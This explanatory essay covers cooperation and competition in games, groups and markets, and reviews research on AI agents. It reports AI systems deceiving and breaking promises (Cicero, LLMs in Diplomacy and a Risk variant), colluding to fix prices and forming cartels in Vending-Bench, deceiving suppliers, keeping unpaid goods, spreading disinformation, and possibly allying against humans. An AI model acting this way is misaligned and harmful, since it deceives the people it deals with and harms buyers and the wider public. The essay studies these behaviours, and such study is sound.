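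Punishing cheats also harms the agent that does it, and the harm grows with the number of cheats, so an agent may do better by leaving a betrayal unpunished. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to, but not quite at, an equilibrium. They suggested that playing repeatedly against the same opponents might make cooperation more stable.

### The dispute over Cicero

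Meta's agent Cicero negotiated in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that it played 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents.

Cicero had a planning module that predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. The planning module updated the plan every time Cicero sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero played the latest version. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero made it but no longer match it by the time the armies moved. Cicero also had a filter to block messages that would hurt its prospects, such as those that told a player which territory Cicero was about to attack.

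Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, as saying Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though "sometimes it changes its mind". The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* goes further, calling Cicero almost entirely honest, and suggests that opponents who knew this could exploit it.

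Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had made the plan with Germany first, so a change of mind can't explain its promise to England. In another game, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The forum post *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that Cicero technically followed its rule against backstabbing while remaining free to change sides.

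Part of the disagreement is about what counts as honesty. Meta designed Cicero to base each message on its current plan, whereas Park and colleagues also expect a player to keep its promises afterwards. The North Sea promise seems dishonest by both standards. But a few transcripts can't show how often this happened, and some false messages were probably mistakes. When experts checked Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 game situations, about 7 percent did not fit its plan.

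Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to count broken promises in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that an AI was playing. Cicero won 20 of the games. The human players took 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. But a program that compared messages with moves found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5 percent of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it could not detect when a player betrayed a general promise of alliance. People reported lying in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of their messages to each other.

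Cicero's victories are weak evidence about alliances because it hardly needed alliances to win. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which some copies could talk and others could not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), their co-author Jonathan May says that Cicero's messages repeat the sort of thing Diplomacy players say and don't reflect what it is doing.

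Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages in a large set of human games. Players gained more supply centres in game years when they discussed moves, built rapport, apologised or complimented others. The correlations were modest, at most 0.24, and causation may run in both directions, since a player who is doing well may find more people willing to talk.

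### Language models as allies

Cicero was built for Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play it without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four such models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but they usually kept promises to stay neutral, which require only leaving another player alone.

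These rates probably overstate how often models deliberately broke promises. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o acted as judges, and they counted a failure to act as a broken promise. In the same project, the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of models' orders as invalid, so a model could break a promise by mistake. Duffy and colleagues also found signs that promises can hold a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 clearly outplayed Kimi K2 when neither could talk, but the gap nearly disappeared when they could. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

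The largest recent experiment uses a simpler game, so that results depend more on negotiation and less on skill with maps. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,100 games of a variant of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and only the first to succeed wins. Players can negotiate in private, share information, agree not to attack and send each other troops, but their deals are not binding.

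In 82 of the games, one person played against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents only, drawn from six models by Google, OpenAI and xAI. People won 41.5 percent of their games and the average agent won 22 percent. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent from the same positions, about as often as the people.

People bargained harder than the average agent. They accepted 56.3 percent of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6 percent for the agents, though this difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in how often they promised troops was much clearer. People did so in about one deal in 16, while the agents made roughly two such promises in every five deals.

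The paper's summary calls humans significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents, but its detailed results support this only for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini kept 77.7 percent. But judging by the private reasoning the agents wrote before acting, Gemini sent deceptive messages in 31 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20 percent for the average agent. The researchers had no such record for the human players, so they could not tell how often people set out to deceive.

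O'Neill and colleagues next changed the instructions of one agent at a time, using 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Propose deals that favour itself more | 30.9% |
| Seek more troops from others | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that could not negotiate was in the same position as C in Gifting. Keeping to one partner raised the share of agreements an agent honored from 70.6 to 77 percent, but the agent probably won less often (the drop could be chance). The agent allowed to deceive did so in 83 percent of its negotiations, up from 21 percent, and still honored 62 percent of its agreements.

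The advice to deceive can't work for everyone, because at most one of the four players wins. If all four received the same instructions, their average win rate could not exceed 25 percent, and they would be dealing with partners who lied most of the time. The experiment did not test whether agents would learn to avoid or punish a deceiver, as the sanctioning agents did in Diplomacy. Software might help them recognise one. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), for example, uses part of Cicero to flag Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

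### From board games to real contests

The toy game Gifting shows that trade can grow while the total payoff stays the same. One clear case is enough to prove this is possible, even if the game doesn't resemble an economy. But the game can't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, because its designers fixed the total in advance.

The rates of lying and betrayal are even harder to apply to other settings, because they depend on what the agents are told. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the instructions tell each agent that only one player can win, and they name the tool for private conversations "Collude". A purchasing agent with orders to keep its suppliers happy might behave quite differently. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that during the game the models engaged in deception and betrayal that they would have refused if asked directly. An agent that behaves well under ordinary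 instructions may therefore not do so in a contest.

Board games also lack much of what restrains people in business and politics. They have no courts, and a player's reputation usually disappears when the game is over. They also end, which is why the learned deviator could wait until little time was left for revenge. Two firms that expect to trade for decades have no obvious last turn, though a firm about to drive its rival out of business may expect one.

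Tests of two-party bargaining leave out rivals. *PieArena* (2026) has copies of the same model negotiate with each other and measures the total value of their deals. With extra software to support their reasoning, none of the models did significantly worse than pairs of people. A high score means that two negotiators can find a good deal for themselves, but the test includes no third party who could lose from that deal.

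Riker's principle remains largely untested on AI agents. Gifting has three players, so any alliance short of the whole group is a pair, and the agents had no choice of size. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that experiments with language models have often involved only two or three agents, too few to study coalitions properly. Its own model allows each agent to belong to only one coalition at a time, on the grounds that limits on computing keep an agent from working for several at once. This rule suits teams of agents with separate tasks better than it suits a rivalry like the one between A, B and C, where B shared its technology with both of the others.

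## How rivalry between groups raises cooperation inside them

The rivalry with Cedar led Alder and Birch to cooperate by making honesty more rewarding than cheating. Rivalry can also raise cooperation when each member's reward for cheating stays the same. The psychologist Gary Bornstein designed the intergroup prisoner's dilemma game to study this. Unlike the allies in Diplomacy, its players cannot change groups.

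### A sacrifice that helps one group and costs both

In *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, Weisel and Zultan use a version with two groups of three players. Each player starts with 140 points and decides whether to contribute. A player who contributes gives up 50 points. Each member of that player's group, including the contributor, then gains 30 points, and each member of the other group loses 30.

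A contributor gets back 30 of the 50 points and so loses 20, whatever anyone else does. The contributor's group gains 90 points in return for the 50, a net gain of 40. But the other group loses 90, so each contribution reduces the six players' combined total by 50 points. If each group acts as a unit, the payoffs per player are as follows, with group A's first.

| | Nobody in B contributes | Everyone in B contributes |
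|---|---|---|
| **Nobody in A contributes** | 140, 140 | 50, 180 |
| **Everyone in A contributes** | 180, 50 | 90, 90 |

Goren and Bornstein explain that the game contains two dilemmas. Within a group, each member does best by keeping the 50 points, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Between the groups, contributing is each group's better choice whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if nobody contributed. Each player gets 140 points if nobody contributes and 90 if everyone does.

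To isolate the effect of rivalry, experimenters compare this game with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma that has the same costs and benefits inside the group but doesn't affect the other group. A selfish player would contribute in neither game. A player who cared equally about everyone would contribute only in the ordinary game, where each contribution creates 40 points instead of destroying 50.

In a laboratory experiment, Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that 54.7 percent of people contributed when there was a rival group and 27.2 percent when there was not, according to *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021).

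### When the effect disappears

The effect is less reliable than it appears from those figures. In Weisel and Zultan's own experiment, 444 participants in Jena, Germany, each made a single decision. With instructions like Bornstein's, which compared the two groups' total contributions, 41.7 percent contributed when there was a rival group and 38.3 percent when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Rivalry had a clear effect only on participants whom a separate test classed as pro-social, meaning willing to give up money for others. Among them, the share who contributed rose from 33 to 55 percent.

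In a one-sided version of the conflict, one group's contributions hurt the other but not the reverse. Being under threat affected contributions more than having a chance to do harm. In the group that could be hurt, 60.4 percent contributed, compared with 37.5 percent in the other.

Some participants read instructions that described how each contribution affected each individual, without comparing the groups. The payoffs were identical, but with this wording, rivalry lowered contributions from 41.7 to 22.2 percent. Weisel and Zultan conclude that people help their group when they see it as under threat, but look after themselves when they see the threat as personal.

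This kind of loyalty doesn't require hatred of the rival. In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (2008), Halevy and colleagues let players choose between a pool that only helped their own group and one that also harmed the other. Players mostly chose the first. However, Weisel and Zultan point out that experiments with this game used the individual wording, which may not have aroused group loyalty. Their later study, in which half the groups could chat before deciding, is better evidence. Groups that talked about helping each other contributed more, while talk of beating or harming the rival made no difference.

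In Bornstein's game, a group's winnings come from its rivals. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment with a different design, in which competition between groups raised both contributions and average earnings, so rivalry does not always waste the players' resources.

### Selection within and between groups

Darwin suggested that tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat other tribes. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* recounts critics' objection that free riders would do better than altruists inside every tribe, so altruism could never become common enough to matter.

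A small calculation shows how both can be right. Take two groups of 100 people, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Altruists help everyone in their group, so a non-altruist leaves 1.8 offspring in the first group and 1.2 in the second. Helping reduces altruists' own reproduction, so they leave 0.1 fewer offspring than non-altruists in the same group. In the next generation, the share of altruists falls in both groups, from 80 to 79.1 percent and from 20 to 18.6 percent. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to 54.5 percent, because the group with more altruists grew faster. If nothing else happened, non-altruists would eventually take over both groups. For altruism to last, something has to keep replacing groups that have few altruists with groups that have many.

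Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that war between groups of early humans raised cooperation inside them. In their simulation, each person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Only tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with other groups. Within a group, therefore, a tolerant person who gives nothing does best.

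In Choi and Bowles's model, only people who are both parochial and altruistic will fight. When two groups meet on hostile terms, a larger difference in their shares of fighters makes war more likely, and the group with more fighters usually wins. Fighters on both sides may die, but the losing side suffers further deaths, and the winners' offspring replace the dead. Choi and Bowles deliberately left out other ways for altruistic groups to expand.

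In simulations with 20 groups, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful condition, about 4 percent of people were parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike condition, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could move from one to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread alone, because altruists lost out to free riders when there were no wars, and hostile people who weren't altruists gave up the gains from trade but wouldn't fight. War killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation in the warlike condition, less than a third of an estimate from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the result doesn't depend on exaggerated violence.

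The main objection is that simpler explanations may be enough. One is kin selection, in which a gene for helping can spread if the benefit to a relative, multiplied by the share of genes the relative and helper have in common, exceeds the helper's loss. Early humans lived in small bands with many relatives. Another explanation is reputation. People who help their group may receive help later, or their group may become known for defending itself. Weisel and Zultan's 2021 review cites work by Hugh-Jones and Zultan in which a group's reputation supports cooperation during conflict, even where cooperation would fail in peacetime.

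Choi and Bowles reply that their simulated groups are fairly large, people choose mates at random, and a quarter of each generation moves to another group, so close kin don't stay together. They also cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave money to members of their own language group. The recipient gained exactly what the giver lost, so kin selection would not favour the gift even between identical twins. The participants in Jena had no reputation to gain, because they made only one decision in randomly formed groups.

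These replies show that rivalry can produce altruism without kinship, but not that it did so in human history. A habit that evolved among relatives or long-term neighbours might also carry over to strangers in a laboratory, where it no longer benefits the person who has it. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

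### Teams of language models

Rivalry between groups might affect AI agents even though they have no genes for fighting, because they learned from text written by people and their developers can place them in teams. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether such rivalry makes them cooperate. It started from the theory of super-additive cooperation (Efferson et al., 2024), which holds that neither repeated interactions nor competition between groups reliably sustains human cooperation alone, but that the two together do, even at a first meeting.

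The researchers ran tournaments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with six copies of the same model. The instructions called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the agents. There were three conditions:

- **Repeated play:** every agent met every other, with the goal of the highest personal score.
- **Group competition:** agents formed two teams of three and met only members of the other team, with the goal of the highest team score.
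- **Both:** agents met teammates and opponents, with the goal of the highest personal and team score.

Each model played five tournaments per condition. The first figure in each cell is the share of all choices that were cooperative, and the second is the same share for opening rounds only, when an agent didn't know whom it was facing.

| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
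| Qwen3 14b | 22%, 27% | 23%, 26% | 32%, 39% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21%, 29% | 13%, 29% | 43%, 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50%, 61% | 59%, 71% | 55%, 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the theory, since both cooperated most in the combined condition. Cogito didn't fit, because it cooperated most when it met only opponents and treated teammates and opponents much alike. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, because it answered more questions about it wrongly. The differences in opening rounds are less certain than those over all rounds.

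Even for Qwen3 and Phi4, the experiment can't show that rivalry caused the increase. In the combined condition, agents had teammates to cooperate with and an instruction to raise the team's score. Two teammates who both cooperate earn 6 points a round for their team, compared with 5 if one cheats and 2 if both do, so the instruction gives teammates a reason to cooperate even without a rival team. Most of the extra cooperation came from matches between teammates. In opening rounds, agents didn't know who their opponent was, but there was a two-in-five chance it was a teammate, which could explain some of the extra cooperation there too. A fairer test would first give agents teams and a team goal without a rival, then add the rival.

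A larger study comes closer to isolating the effect of an outside threat. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names, had them share out points for ten rounds, and then measured how many more points each gave to its own group than to the other. For some agents, the script continued with five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed theirs. These extra rounds had no consistent effect on favouritism across 15 OpenAI models. They raised it by 2.4 points out of 10 in GPT-4o and lowered it by 2 points in GPT-5.1. The effect of an outside threat thus seems no more reliable with language models than it was with people in Jena.

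The agents' choices depended more on what they had seen others do than on the group name. When they could keep points for themselves, the name alone produced a gap of only about 2 points. In 11 of the 15 models, ten rounds of shared history added another 3.5 to 8. Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. When the script showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism nearly vanished, and when it showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did the same. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 choices after real play, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a script in which each group had favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but barely copied favouritism towards its own group.

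### Would AIs form one group?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that these mechanisms could work against people. Competition between groups makes members kind to one another and vicious to outsiders, and AIs are more likely to see other AIs than humans as members of their group. Hendrycks argues that all-AI groups would outcompete mixed ones. Kinship would not protect humans either, since we are more closely related to cows than to AIs. On this view, more cooperation among AIs could be bad for everyone else, whether or not a coalition of them would seize what humans own.

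Some evidence supports the premise that AIs would side with each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling models how similar another agent's decisions are to theirs can lead them to cooperate, though models differ greatly in how they respond. When models judged another model's reasoning for themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites work by Laurito and colleagues on language models' preference for text written by language models, but this preference is weak evidence that a model would take another model's side in a conflict.

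Other experiments suggest that AIs would split into many groups. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave 9 to 25 agents from several model families a shared task, such as electing a leader. No agent gained by supporting its own family, but when agents could see family names, they split into factions by name, and their success rate in tasks that required agreement fell from 96 to 81 percent. The factions followed the names even when the researchers shuffled them, so that a Qwen model might carry another family's label. Colour labels also produced factions, but agents without labels did not form them.

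Agents that divide so easily over a colour might also divide over the label "human". *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 64 agents allocate points between members of two groups. The agents favoured their own group when the other consisted of AIs, but not when they were told it was entirely human. The favouritism persisted when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a person. These studies count against the idea that AIs already form one group. They can't rule out that AIs will form one later, because they involve small stakes and current models, whereas Hendrycks is concerned with what competition would select for over time.

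The alternative is a world in which mixed groups of humans and AIs compete with each other. Alder, which has human owners and staff and an AI agent, already competes with similar firms. Rivalry between such groups could draw the people and AIs in each closer together. Hendrycks leaves room for this by saying that mixed groups lose "unless humans add value".

How much a member must contribute to keep a place in the group depends on whether places are scarce. In Bornstein's game, each contributor is worth 30 points to every other member, so the group would lose by expelling one and leaving the place empty. If an AI worth 35 points to each member could take the place, the group would gain by replacing the person, even though the person was still useful. Hendrycks expects humans eventually to have little to offer much more capable AIs. If so, humans might not keep their places even without competition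 for them.

Mixed groups would not protect everyone, even while humans remained useful. If a team of people and AIs cooperated perfectly against a rival team that did nothing, each member of the rival team, human or AI, would end with 50 points instead of 140.

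## Cooperation and competition among AI agents in markets

In Bornstein's game, the members of a group cooperate at the expense of a rival group, whereas competing sellers who cooperate on price harm their customers.

Suppose Cedar has gone bankrupt, and the AI agents of Alder and Birch now set the prices of the only two bottled drinks in town. Each day, 100 people consider buying one. Sixty of them would pay up to $3 and the other 40 up to $2. A drink costs $1 to produce. Buyers choose the cheaper firm, and the firms split them evenly if their prices are equal. To keep the table small, the agents can charge only $2 or $3. Each cell shows Alder's daily profit, Birch's daily profit and the buyers' savings, which are the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

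| | Birch charges $2 | Birch charges $3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder charges $2** | 50, 50, 60 | 100, 0, 60 |
| **Alder charges $3** | 0, 100, 60 | 60, 60, 0 |

As long as at least one firm charges $2, the two firms share exactly $100, so their rivalry is zero-sum. It saves the buyers $60 a day compared with both firms charging $3. If both charge $3, each firm earns $10 more than when both charge $2, but 40 people go without a drink, the other 60 each pay $1 more, and the firms and buyers together are $40 worse off. For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $3 is cooperation, and the buyers do best if the sellers fail to cooperate.

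### High prices without an agreement

On any single day, charging $2 is dominant. But the agents meet every day, so they can hold the price at $3 without communicating. Suppose each agent charges $3 until the other undercuts it, then charges $2 for five days, then goes back to $3. Undercutting brings in an extra $40 on the first day but costs the undercutter $10 on each of the five days of the price war, for a net loss of $10. The threat is believable because neither agent could earn more during the war by raising its price alone. And because the war ends, a single mistake doesn't permanently end the $3 price, whereas it would under the grim trigger.

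*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can arrive by themselves at what economists call tacit collusion, keeping prices high without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that continually updates an estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The result held with different numbers of firms, unequal costs or demand, and added uncertainty.

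According to studies reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), prices may end up competitive or not depending on whether the algorithm learns only from the profits it earned or also from those that other prices would have earned. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so for some years economists could reasonably doubt that firms would ever use it.

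### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The firms' products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm sold more without taking every buyer. In each round, the agents saw both firms' recent prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave themselves notes for the next round. They didn't know how demand worked or that their competitor was a program, and they couldn't message each other. Their main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit.

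Each unit cost 1 to produce. If each firm chose its best price for a single round, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. At that price, each firm would sell about 37 units a round instead of 47 and earn about 50% more.

The researchers ran 21 trials with each of two prompts. Both instructed the agent to explore many strategies. The "profit prompt" added that it should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" included the statement that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. The table gives average prices and profits per firm over the last 50 rounds for these trials and two later experiments.

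| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

With the profit prompt, GPT-4 usually charged even more than with the undercutting prompt, and sometimes more than a monopolist would. Profits came close to the monopoly level. A difference in knowledge doesn't explain the different results, because agents with each prompt said yes every time Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price would sell more.

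Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference to collusion. It should have made collusion harder, because later punishment matters less to an agent with that preference. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future may have led the model to give it more weight.

In another experiment, an agent with the profit prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. A firm choosing its agent's instructions therefore has some of the same incentive to undercut as a firm choosing its price.

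To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect the price, but these changes are small compared with the 0.22 gap between the competitive price and what GPT-4 charged with the undercutting prompt.

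The evidence that agents punished each other is weaker. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the response was a fifth of that. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but such a mild response might not deter a competitor determined to undercut. The prospect of a price war may have done more to keep prices up than actual retaliation.

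A shopkeeper who wanted to avoid colluding with other sellers might first ask the model whether it would lead them to do so. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this, it said it wouldn't. Several honest shopkeepers could receive the same assurance and still end up charging their customers too much.

### Auctions and shared markets

Cooperation between buyers can harm a seller in the same way. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value, and each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of that value. The average profit was only 0.6 percent for agents whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

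Agents that can talk to each other may openly propose a price. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reproduces messages that language models sent to other sellers in a simulated auction, including "Set min ask 66 to maintain profit. Cost 65. Avoid undercutting."

Sellers can also reduce competition by dividing up what they sell. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and the total supply determined each product's price. The agents divided the market between them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also reports collusion among groups of Claude agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). A Chinese summary of that research, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), says the agents could fix prices through public signals without communicating directly.

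### Cartels in a vending-machine business

The company Andon Labs tests models in a longer and less tidy simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location as its competitors and tries to make as much money as it can. The models buy from suppliers, set prices and handle complaints, and they can email each other.

Several models formed cartels. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Fable 5 described price fixing as "unethical and illegal,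 even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

Willingness to collude hasn't risen or fallen steadily as models have become more capable. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. This suggests that developers can change the behaviour, but the tests don't show what Anthropic changed or whether Opus 5.5 would avoid the silent collusion that Fish and colleagues observed.

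Some cartels collapsed immediately. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were all paying $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, giving up 1 cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight and Opus cut its own price to $2.14, after which Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

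This broken promise saved buyers only a cent. Even after sellers break a promise, the price can stay far above cost, especially if the price war stops after one cut. Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

### Do the experiments overstate the danger?

Most of these markets have only two or three sellers, and collusion is much easier for two sellers than for ten. Suppose ten firms sold drinks to the same 100 people. At $3, each would earn $12 a day. A firm that undercut the rest would earn $100 that day, $88 more, while each day of a price war would cost it only $2. The war would have to last more than 44 days to deter undercutting, compared with more than four days with two firms. Collusion is also harder in real markets because firms have different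 costs, new competitors can enter, and buyers can look elsewhere.

Better pricing software may help buyers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes the arguments made by defenders of pricing algorithms. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use them respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts give cartel members more incentive to undercut the agreed price when they expect high demand, because undercutting is most profitable then.

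Speed can also make collusion easier. If competitors can match a price cut within an hour, a firm that cuts its price gains extra sales for only that hour, so the threat of even a short price war is enough to deter the cut.

Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software can also collude outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, a single adopter's margins should have risen too. The result fits collusion better, though it comes from markets with two sellers, as do most of the experimental results. The review also cites a study by Musolff that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

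None of this field research shows language models colluding. Fish and colleagues note that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite evidence that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster. But a firm's markup can rise because it forecasts demand better or charges different customers different prices, even if its competitors still set prices by hand.

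### When competition does the harm

Price agreements harm buyers by weakening competition. But if sellers compete by misleading buyers, more competition can leave buyers worse off. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models acting as sellers, election candidates and social media users to win over simulated audiences. The models' conduct worsened as they became more successful.

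| Setting | Gain in success | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The same problems appeared when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou use "Moloch's Bargain" to mean competitive success that reduces alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

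An increase of 188.6 percent nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but the total may still be small if there was little to begin with. The results also don't show that the deception caused the gains, since the models might have become more persuasive in other ways. And the audiences were simulated, whereas a real customer who discovers a lie may never come back.

Even if deception works, the candidates' gains would largely cancel out if they all used models trained this way, because vote shares add up to 100 percent. The same happened to the players' gains in the contest for a prize of 90. Voters would still be exposed to the extra disinformation.

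The vending-machine tests also show that a model can refuse to join a cartel and still cheat. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 deceived suppliers, although none of them colluded. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for.

But a model can sometimes win without cheating its customers. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Training that rewards profit may favour cheating where a model can get away with it, but a model that is good enough at the rest of the business can treat its customers more fairly and still win.

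### Agents that bargain for people

An honest deal between one buyer and one seller can also be very uneven. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price between those benefits both, and together they gain $20. At $50 they share the gain equally. When GPT-4 was the buyer in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), it paid an average of $41, so the buyer's side gained $19 and the seller's side gained $1.

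After 100 such deals, the buyer would be $1,900 richer and the seller $100 richer. The seller has no reason to refuse any of them if the alternative is no sale. But if the two later compete for something scarce, such as a building they both want to rent, the buyer has far more to spend.

More recent experiments partly support the idea that the user with the stronger model gets the better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents negotiated the price of consumer goods for both buyers and sellers. Models with more parameters won larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and OpenAI's o3 was the strongest in both roles. The seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's did. If that holds in real shops, a customer would be at a disadvantage even with an agent as good as the company's.

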